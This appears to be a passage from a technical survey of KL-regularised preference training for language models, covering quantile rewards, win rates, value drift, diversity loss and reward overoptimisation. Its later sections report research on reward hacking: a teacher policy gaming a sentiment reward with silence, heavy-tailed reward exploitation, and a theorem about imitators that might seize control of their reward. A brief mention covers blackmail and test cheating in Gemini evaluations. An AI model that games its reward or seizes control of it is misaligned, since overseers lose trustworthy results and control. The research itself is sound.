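*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proves that any reference model's own quantile rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 if no two answers have equal rewards. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) shows that Z(x), normally a sum over every possible answer, therefore equals β(exp(1/β) − 1) for every prompt. With the original rewards, estimating Z(x) at β = 0.1 would take about 10^40 sampled answers if those rewards followed a normal distribution.

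The optimal policy makes an answer more likely only if its reward exceeds β log Z(x). At β = 0.1 this threshold is 0.77, so only the top 23% of the reference model's answers become more likely. The best answers become about 10 times as likely, and a median answer becomes about one-fifteenth as likely. The optimal policy beats the reference model in 90% of comparisons, as judged by the same reward. These numbers are the same for a weak reference model and a strong one, so a 90% win rate against the reference shows that training worked but not that the answers are good.

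Using ranks discards the size of the differences between rewards. If a reference model's answers to one prompt have rewards between 7.0 and 7.1, and its answers to another have rewards between 1 and 9, the quantile reward treats the gap between the best and worst answers as the same for both prompts. This removes differences in scale that come from a poorly calibrated reward model, but it also removes real differences in how much the choice of answer matters.

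Knowing Z(x) lets Matrenok and colleagues train on single answers instead of pairs. Their method, QRPO, minimises

( q(x, y) − β log Z − β log( π(y|x) / ref(y|x) ) )²

Unlike DPO with one label per pair, QRPO sets a fixed target log-ratio for each answer. With β at 0.1, the target for an answer with a quantile of 0.9 is 1.3 nats, which would make the answer about 3.7 times as probable as it is under the reference model.

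Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, REBEL (which fits differences in reward), and SimPO (which uses no reference model). They trained 225 models per method and selected the best on separate validation data. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for models trained on two datasets, and the average share of tests passed on LeetCode programming problems.

| Method | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | Llama 8B, LeetCode |
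|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.7% | 39.4% | 42.1% | 38.8% | 30.2% |
| REBEL | 46.3% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 31.5% | 26.1% |
| SimPO | 49.2% | 47.0% | 44.0% | 38.8% | 22.3% |
| QRPO | 50.6% | 49.8% | 44.4% | 38.8% | 32.7% |

QRPO was best or joint best in every column, often by a small margin. The chat models were trained with only one reference answer per prompt for Magpie-Air and three for UltraFeedback. With one reference answer, the quantile can only be 0 or 1, so the results aren't evidence that a finely graded quantile helps. Magpie-Air's answers came from a stronger model and mostly scored near the top of the reference model's range, where extra reference answers add little information. When the training answers came from the reference model itself, performance kept improving as Matrenok and colleagues sampled more reference answers.

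Balashankar and colleagues used 100 reference answers per prompt to train PaLM 2 S with PPO. At a given KL divergence, the quantile reward gave higher win rates than competing methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, and similar win rates on summaries. It roughly matched GRPO, which compares each answer with fresh answers from the current policy, so it needs more sampling during training.

### Win rate as the objective

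If no two answers have equal rewards, the average quantile reward of a policy is its win rate against the reference model. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that preference data alone can't support any other kind of evaluation. They set two conditions. When the model and its opponent each give one fixed answer, the score must rise with the chance that people prefer the model's answer. The score must also weight prompts and answers by how often they occur. They prove that only one family of measures meets both:

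the average of h( probability that the model's answer beats the opponent's )

where h is any increasing function. Ranking accuracy fails because it can depend on answers that the model would almost never give.

If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the designs above all belong to this family. The contrastive reward sets h to the log-odds of winning, the log-sigmoid sets it to the logarithm of the probability, and Fu and colleagues' sigmoid sets it to the probability itself. Without a KL penalty, all three would then have the same optimal policy, which would be the best against every opponent, but with a penalty their optimal policies differ.

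Zhang and Ranganath compared the three functions on Pythia-2.8B, using PPO. With a Bradley-Terry reward model and β at 0.1, the win rates over the starting model on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues were 69% for log-odds, 42% for the logarithm and 70% for the plain probability. On a second dataset they were 67%, 61% and 54%, in the same order. No function was consistently best across the settings they tried. The amount by which training reduced its loss predicted the win rate much better than the choice of function did, which suggests that some of the differences between reward designs reflect how easy they are to optimise with PPO.

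A developer can reasonably want more than the proof's conditions allow. A model that is slightly better than the reference model on 90% of prompts and dangerous on the other 10% has a win rate of 90%. The function h can give more weight to lopsided preferences, but the share of people who prefer one answer doesn't measure how much harm the other does. The data also can't determine which opponent to use. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the best answer is A against an opponent that always gives B, but C against one that always gives A.

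### How the opponent changes the ranking

AI judges show such cycles. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo compare answers from sets of three models on the AlpacaEval prompts. Its preferences were inconsistent on 4% to 8% of prompts, most often when the models were close in quality. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, the figure was 21% to 23%. A bias towards answers in a particular position caused part of the inconsistency, but cycles remained on prompts where swapping the order didn't change the verdict.

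The cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over all the prompts, but the win rates still didn't fit a single scale. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. On a single scale, GPT-4-Turbo would also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. Small discrepancies like this can reorder models that are close together. When each of 20 models took a turn as the opponent, only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 lists.

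Comparing every model with every other, rather than with AlpacaEval's usual single reference model, raised the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%. Changing the judge's instructions helped less. *ELSPR* (2025) proposes removing inconsistent preferences from the judge's training data instead.

An opponent can also distort a ranking by being too strong or too weak, even if the judge is consistent. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried 22 models as the opponent on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0 and collected about 866,000 comparisons from five judges. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B as the opponent, the ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the one from comparing all pairs of models. With o3, the strongest model, as the opponent, the correlation was 0.82.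 Because o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, results on those prompts could not show which of the others was better. The choice of opponent affected the rankings about as much as the choice of judge.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that, with o3 as the opponent, detecting a 55–45 advantage between two models would take about 1,370 prompts, nearly twice as many as the benchmark has. A weak opponent can cause the same problem. If a developer compares several trained models only with their shared reference model, and each beats it on nearly every prompt, the win rates contain little information about which is best. For two or three models, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing them with one another.

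## Which habits of the reference model survive preference training?

Models often keep many of their old habits after preference training. They may still rank many pairs of answers in the wrong order, lean the same way on political questions and give the same few kinds of answer. The KL penalty is a plausible cause, but the reference model is usually also the initial model, so a habit can also survive because the preference pairs contain no information about it or because training stops before the weights have moved far enough. Few studies change the reference term while keeping the starting weights and the data fixed.

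### Rankings that stay wrong

Chen and colleagues, who derived the loss threshold for correcting a ranking, also measured how well finished models rank preference pairs. In 2024 they tested four public models of about 7 billion parameters on samples of 1,000 examples from several common preference datasets. Ranking accuracy was mostly below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Reference models also ranked pairs poorly. Fine-tuning pretrained models on the preferred answers barely helped, since imitating good answers doesn't teach a model what is worse about the others.

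For one dataset, AlpacaFarm, Chen and colleagues calculated the accuracy of a perfectly trained model from the share of raters who preferred each answer. This accuracy depends on β, so the table gives the median over a range of β values. The last two columns use the average log probability per token, which removes the advantage of short answers.

| Model | Ranking accuracy | Ideal | Per-token accuracy | Per-token ideal |
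|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The gaps run from 19 to 59 percentage points. The ideal figures already account for the reference model's influence, so that influence can't by itself explain most of the shortfall. Training must have ended far from the optimum. The ideal figures may be somewhat too high, because Chen and colleagues set the share just below 100% where the raters were unanimous. Under the odds rule, a share that high outweighs almost any reference model.

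They then ran DPO on GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, using HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. At its lowest validation loss, the Pythia run had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrong rankings. It corrected many more later, but only long after it had begun to overfit. Developers normally keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, so they keep most of the initial model's rankings.

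To test the reference term directly, Chen and colleagues multiplied it by a factor γ. With c as the reference model's gap in favour of the rejected answer, as before, the margin becomes

β × ( the policy's gap in favour of the chosen answer + γc )

When γ is 1, this is ordinary DPO. When γ is 0, the loss no longer includes the reference model, but training still starts from the same weights. The table shows what happens to a pair that the initial model ranks wrongly by 20 nats, with β at 0.1.

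| γ | Loss at the start | Loss at which the ranking becomes correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.13 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

The policy has to close the same 20-nat gap in every row. But when γ is 2, the loss starts low, so the gradient on this pair is only about a seventh as large as when γ is 0.

Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with nine values of γ between 0 and 2. While the weights stayed near their starting point, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. In models whose weights had moved further, ranking accuracy was higher but win rate was lower. The two measures agreed best when γ was large. Every run used the same data and starting weights, so this is good evidence that the reference term helps to preserve wrong rankings and that preserving them can be worthwhile, though it comes from one small model and one dataset.

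### Better answers without better rankings

Win rate can improve while rankings stay wrong because the two measures are based on different answers. Ranking accuracy compares the probabilities the model assigns to two fixed texts, and the model may never write either of them. For win rate, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 500 answers the model wrote.

The earlier reference model gives polite answers 20% of the time. If training makes every polite answer 1.5 nats more likely relative to every rude one, that share rises to 53%, which a judge would certainly notice. But a particular polite answer that began 20 nats behind a particular rude one is still 18.5 nats behind, so the pair counts as wrong both before and after training.

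The opposite can also happen if a long run of DPO fixes a ranking but shifts probability to poor answers through likelihood displacement. Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing the margins too far damages writing abilities the model learned in pretraining. The loss on held-out pairs was still falling when the win rate began to drop, so a developer watching only the loss would have missed the decline.

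### Opinions that come from supervised fine-tuning

Users can see a model's opinions, though its wrong rankings may be invisible to them. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked opinions through training with 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and the death penalty. They took the questions from prompts written by people in 75 countries. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. A model's stance on a topic is the average of these probabilities, and its drift is the change in that average between two checkpoints. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications and found 92% agreement.

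The models were Llama 3 with 3 or 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 4 or 8 billion. SFT on two datasets meant to teach instruction following also changed the models' stances quickly, in a direction that depended on the dataset. On immigration, training the smaller Llama on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training it on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. These shifts match the datasets' own examples on these topics, where 72% of WildChat's were neutral, mostly refusals, and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

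Bhatia and colleagues then applied PPO, DPO and SimPO (which has no reference model in its loss), using UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They conclude that this stage caused little or no drift, which fairly describes most of their results. On UltraFeedback, however, support for action on climate change rose by 20 points under PPO and 27 under SimPO.

They attribute the small drift to the data. In both datasets, the chosen and rejected answers to a question usually take nearly the same stance and differ in tone, length or style. If both answers decline to take sides on abortion, training a model to prefer the better-written one doesn't teach it which side to take. To test this explanation, they had a Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They then trained some models to prefer the supportive answers and others the opposing ones. The table gives the change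 in the probability of the preferred stance, in percentage points, for the 3-billion-parameter Llama after SFT on WildChat.

| Topic and preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| Abortion, support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| Climate action, support | +5 | +44 | +24 |
| Climate action, oppose | +4 | +57 | +2 |

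The DPO column shows that preference training can overturn opinions learned in SFT when the responses in a pair disagree about them, even with the reference model in the loss. Bhatia and colleagues say that DPO moves a model only part of the way when SFT made the preferred stance unlikely. The immigration figures fit this, but on abortion and climate action DPO moved the model further towards opposition than towards support.

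The table can't show how much the reference term matters, because the methods also differed in learning rate. DPO's rate was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, which may be why DPO moved the model furthest despite using a reference model. SimPO has no reference term, yet its model moved readily towards support and hardly at all towards opposition, so the starting weights and small training steps can preserve a leaning by themselves.

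Bhatia and colleagues attribute the WildChat model's small change under PPO to the KL penalty, and they found that a larger penalty did reduce drift. But PPO with the same settings greatly changed a model that had gone through SFT on Alpaca. Its opposition to immigration rose by 37 points and its opposition to progressive economic policies by 54, both more than under DPO. (The paper prints the same drift figures for the Llama and Qwen versions of this experiment, so one set is probably a mistake, but the other would still show a large change.) The penalty alone therefore doesn't explain why the WildChat model changed so little. One possible reason is that PPO learns only from answers the policy writes, and a model that nearly always refuses to take sides gives PPO few opposing answers to reward.

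Larger models show a similar pattern for safety. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a 2026 post that Bhatia and colleagues cite as a follow-up, Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. They compared these models with the released versions, which had also gone through the later training stages. The team tested the models on moral dilemmas, harmful requests, needless refusals and cheating on programming tasks, and examined their answers to 50,000 user prompts. The SFT-only and released models gave remarkably similar results, which surprised the researchers. They warn that the finding may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

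The Gemini comparison shows that the later stages changed these properties little overall. The cause is unclear because the team didn't vary the reference term or the preference data. The habits may also be hard to remove at their source. In its next post, Google DeepMind's team reports that filtering bad examples out of the SFT data often works surprisingly badly. The team studied traits including confusion about dates, negative emotion and blackmail in a contrived test.

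### Minority preferences and inherited imbalance

The evidence so far points mainly to data, starting weights and early stopping. But Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the reference term itself is responsible, because the KL penalty passes the reference model's imbalances on to the policy even with a perfect reward model and perfect training.

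Xiao and colleagues call their standard preference matching. If 70% of people prefer tea to coffee, a model asked to suggest one of them should suggest tea 70% of the time. As in the earlier example of a 70% majority, the odds rule at β = 1 gives this result only if the reference model splits the two answers evenly. If the reference model suggests tea 99% of the time, coffee falls to 0.4%, although 30% of people prefer it. They call the extreme case, in which one side's preference practically vanishes, preference collapse.

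In pairs of answers sampled from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model usually assigned nearly all the relative probability to one answer, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The imbalance may come partly from length, because each extra token lowers an answer's probability. These probabilities are for exact texts, so the gaps between them exaggerate the difference users would notice.

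Simply dropping the penalty would make matters worse for minorities. A policy that maximises reward alone always gives the answer with the highest reward, even if only 51% of people prefer it. Xiao and colleagues therefore looked for a different penalty or bonus, R(π), that would produce matching. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total, which means that

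r + R(π) + πR′(π)

must be the same for every answer. Under preference matching, r is log π plus a constant. The last two terms, which are the derivative of πR(π), must therefore equal −log π plus a constant. Integrating gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

The constants C₁ and C₂ don't affect the best policy. The average of −log π is the entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. So the solution is to reward this entropy with a weight of exactly 1 and leave out the reference model.

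In practice this produced unnatural text, much as a bonus for randomness had done for Ziegler and colleagues in 2019. OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Perplexity rises as a model becomes less certain of each token. The entropy bonus rewards spreading probability over all possible strings of tokens, almost all of which are meaningless. Xiao and colleagues had to bring the reference model back. Their final method applies the entropy bonus where the reference probability is at least a threshold α, and the ordinary KL penalty everywhere else.

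This repair weakens the argument for fairness, because an opinion that the reference model rarely expresses can fall below the threshold, where the old penalty keeps it rare. Xiao and colleagues' proof of matching is about whole answers, but they used thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5. Those values make sense for single tokens but not for whole answers, since almost no answer of any length is that likely.

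They measured success by the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities for two answers and the reward model's, so lower scores are better. With Llama-2-7B and β at 1, standard RLHF scored 2.23 and the new method 1.57. With OPT-1.3B, the new method's best score was 0.68, compared with 1.16 for standard RLHF. But the Llama model's answers also grew from an average of 108 tokens to 254, close to an apparent limit of about 256. If unequal lengths cause much of the imbalance, making nearly every answer the same length would improve the score without making the model any fairer. The entropy of the answers also fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the method was meant to increase variety. The standard run had barely moved from the reference model, with a divergence of 0.01, so its poor score may partly reflect how little it had learned.

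A more basic objection is that a model doesn't need to give each answer as often as its raters favor it. Someone who asks for the boiling point of water wants the right answer every time, however many raters chose a wrong one. Xiao and colleagues accept this and ask for matching only where the answer depends on taste or opinion. Even there, a user who dislikes coffee gains nothing from a 30% chance of being told to drink it. Describing both drinks, or asking what the user likes, would serve more people than a random draw. Matching makes most sense when the model stands in for a population, as in Xiao and colleagues' example of a restaurant chain that wants to know what share of its customers would order a vegan dish.

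Another problem with matching over exact texts is that it favors recommendations that can be phrased in more ways. If there are 100 ways to recommend tea and 10 ways to recommend coffee, and all 110 answers have the same reward, the matching policy recommends tea 91% of the time, even though people's preferences are evenly split.

### Variety among good answers

Later work extends the argument from minority opinions to variety in general. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) points out that β also controls how sharply the policy favours the majority's answer, so lowering it doesn't solve the problem. The loss of variety also matters for hard problems, because extra attempts don't help if a problem needs coordinate geometry and the model always tries another approach.

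*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) examines tasks where a program marks answers right or wrong, so every correct answer has the same reward. Under the odds rule, the optimal policy then keeps the reference model's proportions between correct answers. If the reference model uses one valid method nine times as often as another, so does the optimal policy, at every value of β. When rewards differ, a small β greatly magnifies the effect of that difference on the odds.

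So an algorithm can lose variety by optimizing the objective correctly. GX-Chen and colleagues propose MARA, which changes the rewards so that the optimal policy gives substantial probability to all the high-reward kinds of answer. Under the odds rule with β at 0.1, a bonus of about 0.22 for the rarer method would even out the nine-to-one case. GX-Chen and colleagues report more variety and better performance in language models and in models that design molecules. MARA worked with both the usual KL divergence and the version that averages over the reference model's answers, and both failed without it. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) takes a more favorable view of replacing the usual divergence, describing this change as a neglected way to keep training from reducing a model's chance of success over many attempts while improving its first.

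*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that maximising average reward pushes the policy to concentrate on a few answers, and that the KL penalty only opposes this pressure. The penalty's effect can be weak. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) points out that a policy can stay fairly close to the reference model while concentrating on a narrow set of high-reward answers. For example, a policy that drops nine-tenths of the reference model's probability and keeps the rest in proportion has a divergence of 2.3 nats. With β at 0.1, the penalty is only 0.23 units of reward. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that variety keeps declining without a KL penalty, and that the penalty preserves some variety if the base model is already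 capable, but lowers training accuracy.

These results are compatible. The penalty preserves variety in the reference model's outputs but doesn't create any, and it also preserves the outputs that model favours. Whether it helps therefore depends on how varied the reference model's outputs are, and SFT may have removed much of that variety.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked this loss across the training stages of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity. Think is the reasoning version, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero goes straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

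| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of Think's loss of diversity happened during SFT, before any reference model was involved. Its SFT answers came from only two teacher models. On a set of contested questions, its final version had lost 78% of the original diversity. Instruct learned from a wider range of sources and kept more diversity until DPO. Both versions used DPO, so the method alone doesn't determine the loss. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after its own SFT, and the two DPO datasets also differed.

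Olmo's reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, yet the average loss of diversity in that stage was small, so diversity doesn't always collapse without one. On GSM8K, however, Instruct lost diversity equal to 37% of the pretrained model's during the same stage. RL-Zero's figure is high partly because some of its behaviour changed little. Its stories beat the pretrained model's only about half the time, while those of Think and Instruct did so more than 97% of the time.

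Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers alone, 83% of the drop remained on a test of following precise instructions, so the models' correct answers had also become less varied. On a set of short programming problems, only 38% remained, and the rest of the drop came from the models making fewer errors.

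## When is staying close to the reference model a safeguard, and when a bias?

Preserving the reference model's behavior is useful if that behavior is better than what training on an imperfect reward would produce. This depends on what the reference model has learned that the reward doesn't capture.

### The reference model as a prior

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) makes a theoretical case for the penalty. Bayesian inference starts with prior probabilities and revises them using evidence. The formula for the optimal policy has the same structure as Bayes' rule.

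| Bayesian inference | Preference training |
|---|---|
| Prior | Reference model's probability of an answer |
| Strength of the evidence for it | exp(r/β) |
| Normalising constant | Z(x) |
| Posterior | Optimal policy's probability of the answer |

In the earlier lunch example, the prior is the customer's default 20% chance of ordering the new dish, and the posterior is the 65% chance when the penalty weight is 0.5. Training with the KL penalty brings the policy as close as possible to the posterior, a standard technique called variational inference.

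Without the penalty, the optimal policy gives only the answers with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues argue that this would be a flaw even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, partly because a model that always gives one answer no longer shows how uncertain it is. But the penalty doesn't guarantee variety. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the posterior can still be narrow when β is small.

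The Bayesian reading explains the form of the penalty, but it doesn't show that the reference model is a good prior. A prior normally measures how plausible each hypothesis is, whereas a reference probability measures how often a model would write an answer. In ordinary inference, evidence also accumulates until it outweighs the prior, so two people with different priors about a coin will nearly agree after a thousand tosses. In preference training, more comparisons make the estimate of r more accurate but don't make r/β larger, so the reference model keeps its full influence unless the developer lowers β. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on such settings.

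### Quality rises, then falls

Staying close to the reference model also has empirical support. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

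The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, these curves fitted the results:

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b log d)

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(a − bd)

Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Under the first curve, the whole gain disappears at about 7.4 times the divergence at which quality peaks, and under the second, at four times that divergence. Reinforcement learning also diverged far more from the reference model than best-of-n did to achieve the same improvement, so no single limit in nats is safe for every method.

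These results support limiting how far a policy moves, but they give less support to using a KL penalty to do it. Most of the runs had no penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the gold score at any given divergence stayed the same, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They warn that this may depend on the training settings.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in methods without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses at seven values of β. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Many runs with a weak constraint peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model deteriorated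 soonest, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO, a loss that aims for a fixed margin between the two answers instead of an ever wider one.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the preference pairs constrain the policy. Suppose the reference model gives three answers equal probability, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy makes the first two answers equally likely. A policy that splits its answers evenly between those two therefore has the same loss as one that gives each of them equally rarely and almost always gives the third, which nobody has judged.

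A tight limit on divergence from the reference model can cause problems too. Answer length explained more of the log-ratio reward in models with a tighter limit. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model kept close to its reference relies more on simple features such as length.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that quality falls at high divergences under both PPO and DPO-like methods, and that weaker optimisation can't repair an unreliable reward. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) try to address reliability more directly. They penalise large gradients during training, rather than using distance from the initial model as a rough guide to where the reward becomes inaccurate. This steers the policy away from sharp peaks in the reward, where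 a small change to an answer produces a suspiciously large change in its score.

The gradient penalty outperformed the KL penalty in RLHF and in mathematics tasks with either a rule-based reward or an AI judge. The supporting proof assumes continuous actions, although text is discrete. The method also may not prevent errors that affect a broad range of answers equally. Still, the results suggest that staying close to the reference model is partly a substitute for knowing where the reward is accurate.

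That reason for staying close to the reference is weaker when a program can check answers however far the policy moves. Ackermann and colleagues note that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped the penalty when training with rule-based rewards. In mathematics training, *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that a stronger penalty delayed training collapse but substantially lowered accuracy. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* attributes the mixed results in this area to the starting model, since staying close to a weak model hinders learning.

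### What a small divergence can hide

Staying close to the reference model protects people only if that model is safe. Developers may hope that learning to imitate people has made it safe. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show how imitation can fail to do so.

Suppose a trusted person never takes some harmful action, and a model that imitates them takes it one time in a thousand because it can't rule out that they would. The imitation is very good, and the person's divergence from the model is only 0.001 nats. But the model's divergence from the person is infinite, because the model gives some probability to an action the person never takes. Reinforcement learning can then make the harmful action common, since raising its probability from one in a thousand to one half requires a divergence of only 2.8 nats from the model.

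Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of a person's behaviour and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. One explanation is that the person will always act normally. Another is that they will act normally until some unprecedented event, then do whatever earns the most reward. Both fit the data equally well, so the imitator can't rule out the second. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the second explanation has about a millionth of the weight of the first. A policy can then follow the second explanation indefinitely with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats. More data helps only because the remaining unprecedented events take longer to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of these descriptions grows extremely slowly.

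Cohen and colleagues also tested whether a real model has a similar weakness. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model without preference training, played a student in a conversation and served as the reference model for a policy playing the teacher. The teacher's reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies. They capped the total divergence at 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

The teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then often said nothing either. The sentiment classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came at the start, because once a transcript contains several silences, Mixtral itself predicts more of them. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the untrained teacher better in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat policy and 89% with the 20-nat policy. Making the conversations longer without raising the total budget didn't make the silences less frequent,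 so a small average per-token penalty can be misleading.

This experiment shows a policy exploiting a simple pattern that the reference model readily continues, but it doesn't confirm the theorem's more alarming prediction about capable agents seizing control of their reward. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation assigns it. With the remaining probability, it asks for help. A policy that stays close to that imitator would, with high probability, be at least as close to the trusted person, but nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator.

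Rare but enormous errors in the reward create a different problem. A reward is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rarer more slowly than exponentially. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, a policy can reach any average reward with arbitrarily little divergence from that model.

Suppose the chance that the reward overrates one of the reference model's answers by at least t is 1/t². The reference model then gives answers overrated by 1,000 or more once in a million times. A policy that gives them once in a thousand times raises its average reward by at least 1, with a KL divergence from the reference model of about 0.006 nats, although 999 of every 1,000 answers are as good as before. It can get the same increase with a divergence of about 0.00001 nats by using answers overrated by a million.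 If the chance were e^(−t) instead, getting the same increase this way would require a divergence of about 1 nat, however extreme the answers.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit if quality has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. Two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, appeared to be light-tailed. A search for strings that the larger one overrated found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best string 1% of the time would have required 13 nats of divergence from the reference model and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Kwa and colleagues caution that real errors probably aren't independent of quality and that future rewards could have heavier tails. A bounded reward would rule out the failure that heavy tails can cause.

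The usual KL penalty can also stay small when training nearly eliminates a kind of answer that the reference model often gives. Suppose the reference model gives one kind of answer 20% of the time and training cuts this to 0.01%. The penalty averages over the policy's answers and comes to only 0.22 nats, while averaging over the reference model's answers gives 1.34 nats. *ARMOR* (2026) reports the same asymmetry in reinforcement learning for reasoning. Raising the penalty weight β greatly reduced the average over the policy's answers, but the average over the reference model's answers fell much more slowly and performance declined, apparently because the policy had lost useful ways of reasoning.

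A small β offers even less protection. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers models that can't represent the ideal target policy, so training has to arrive at a different one. Suppose one available policy gives valid answers 99% of the time but is 5 nats from the reference model, and another gives them 95% of the time at a distance of 0.5 nats. With a reward of 1 for a valid answer, the closer policy has the higher objective at β = 0.1 (0.90 compared with 0.49), but the more distant one does at β = 0.001 (0.985 compared with 0.950).

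### Average welfare within the limit

The rewards in these examples are wrong about a single standard of quality. Users also disagree with one another, and a reference model can make the consequences worse. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each user values every answer between 0 and 1, and chooses between two answers under a personal Bradley-Terry model. A number s determines how reliably users choose the answer they value more. (The paper calls this number β, but it isn't the weight on the KL penalty.)

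They define distortion as the highest average value that any policy within a given KL limit could provide, divided by the average value that the trained policy provides. A distortion of 1 is perfect. When each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

At s = 5 this is about 2.5, so in the worst case users get about 40% of the value they could have had. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound for every reference model and every limit. Its target is a policy that no other policy within the limit would beat in more than half of comparisons.

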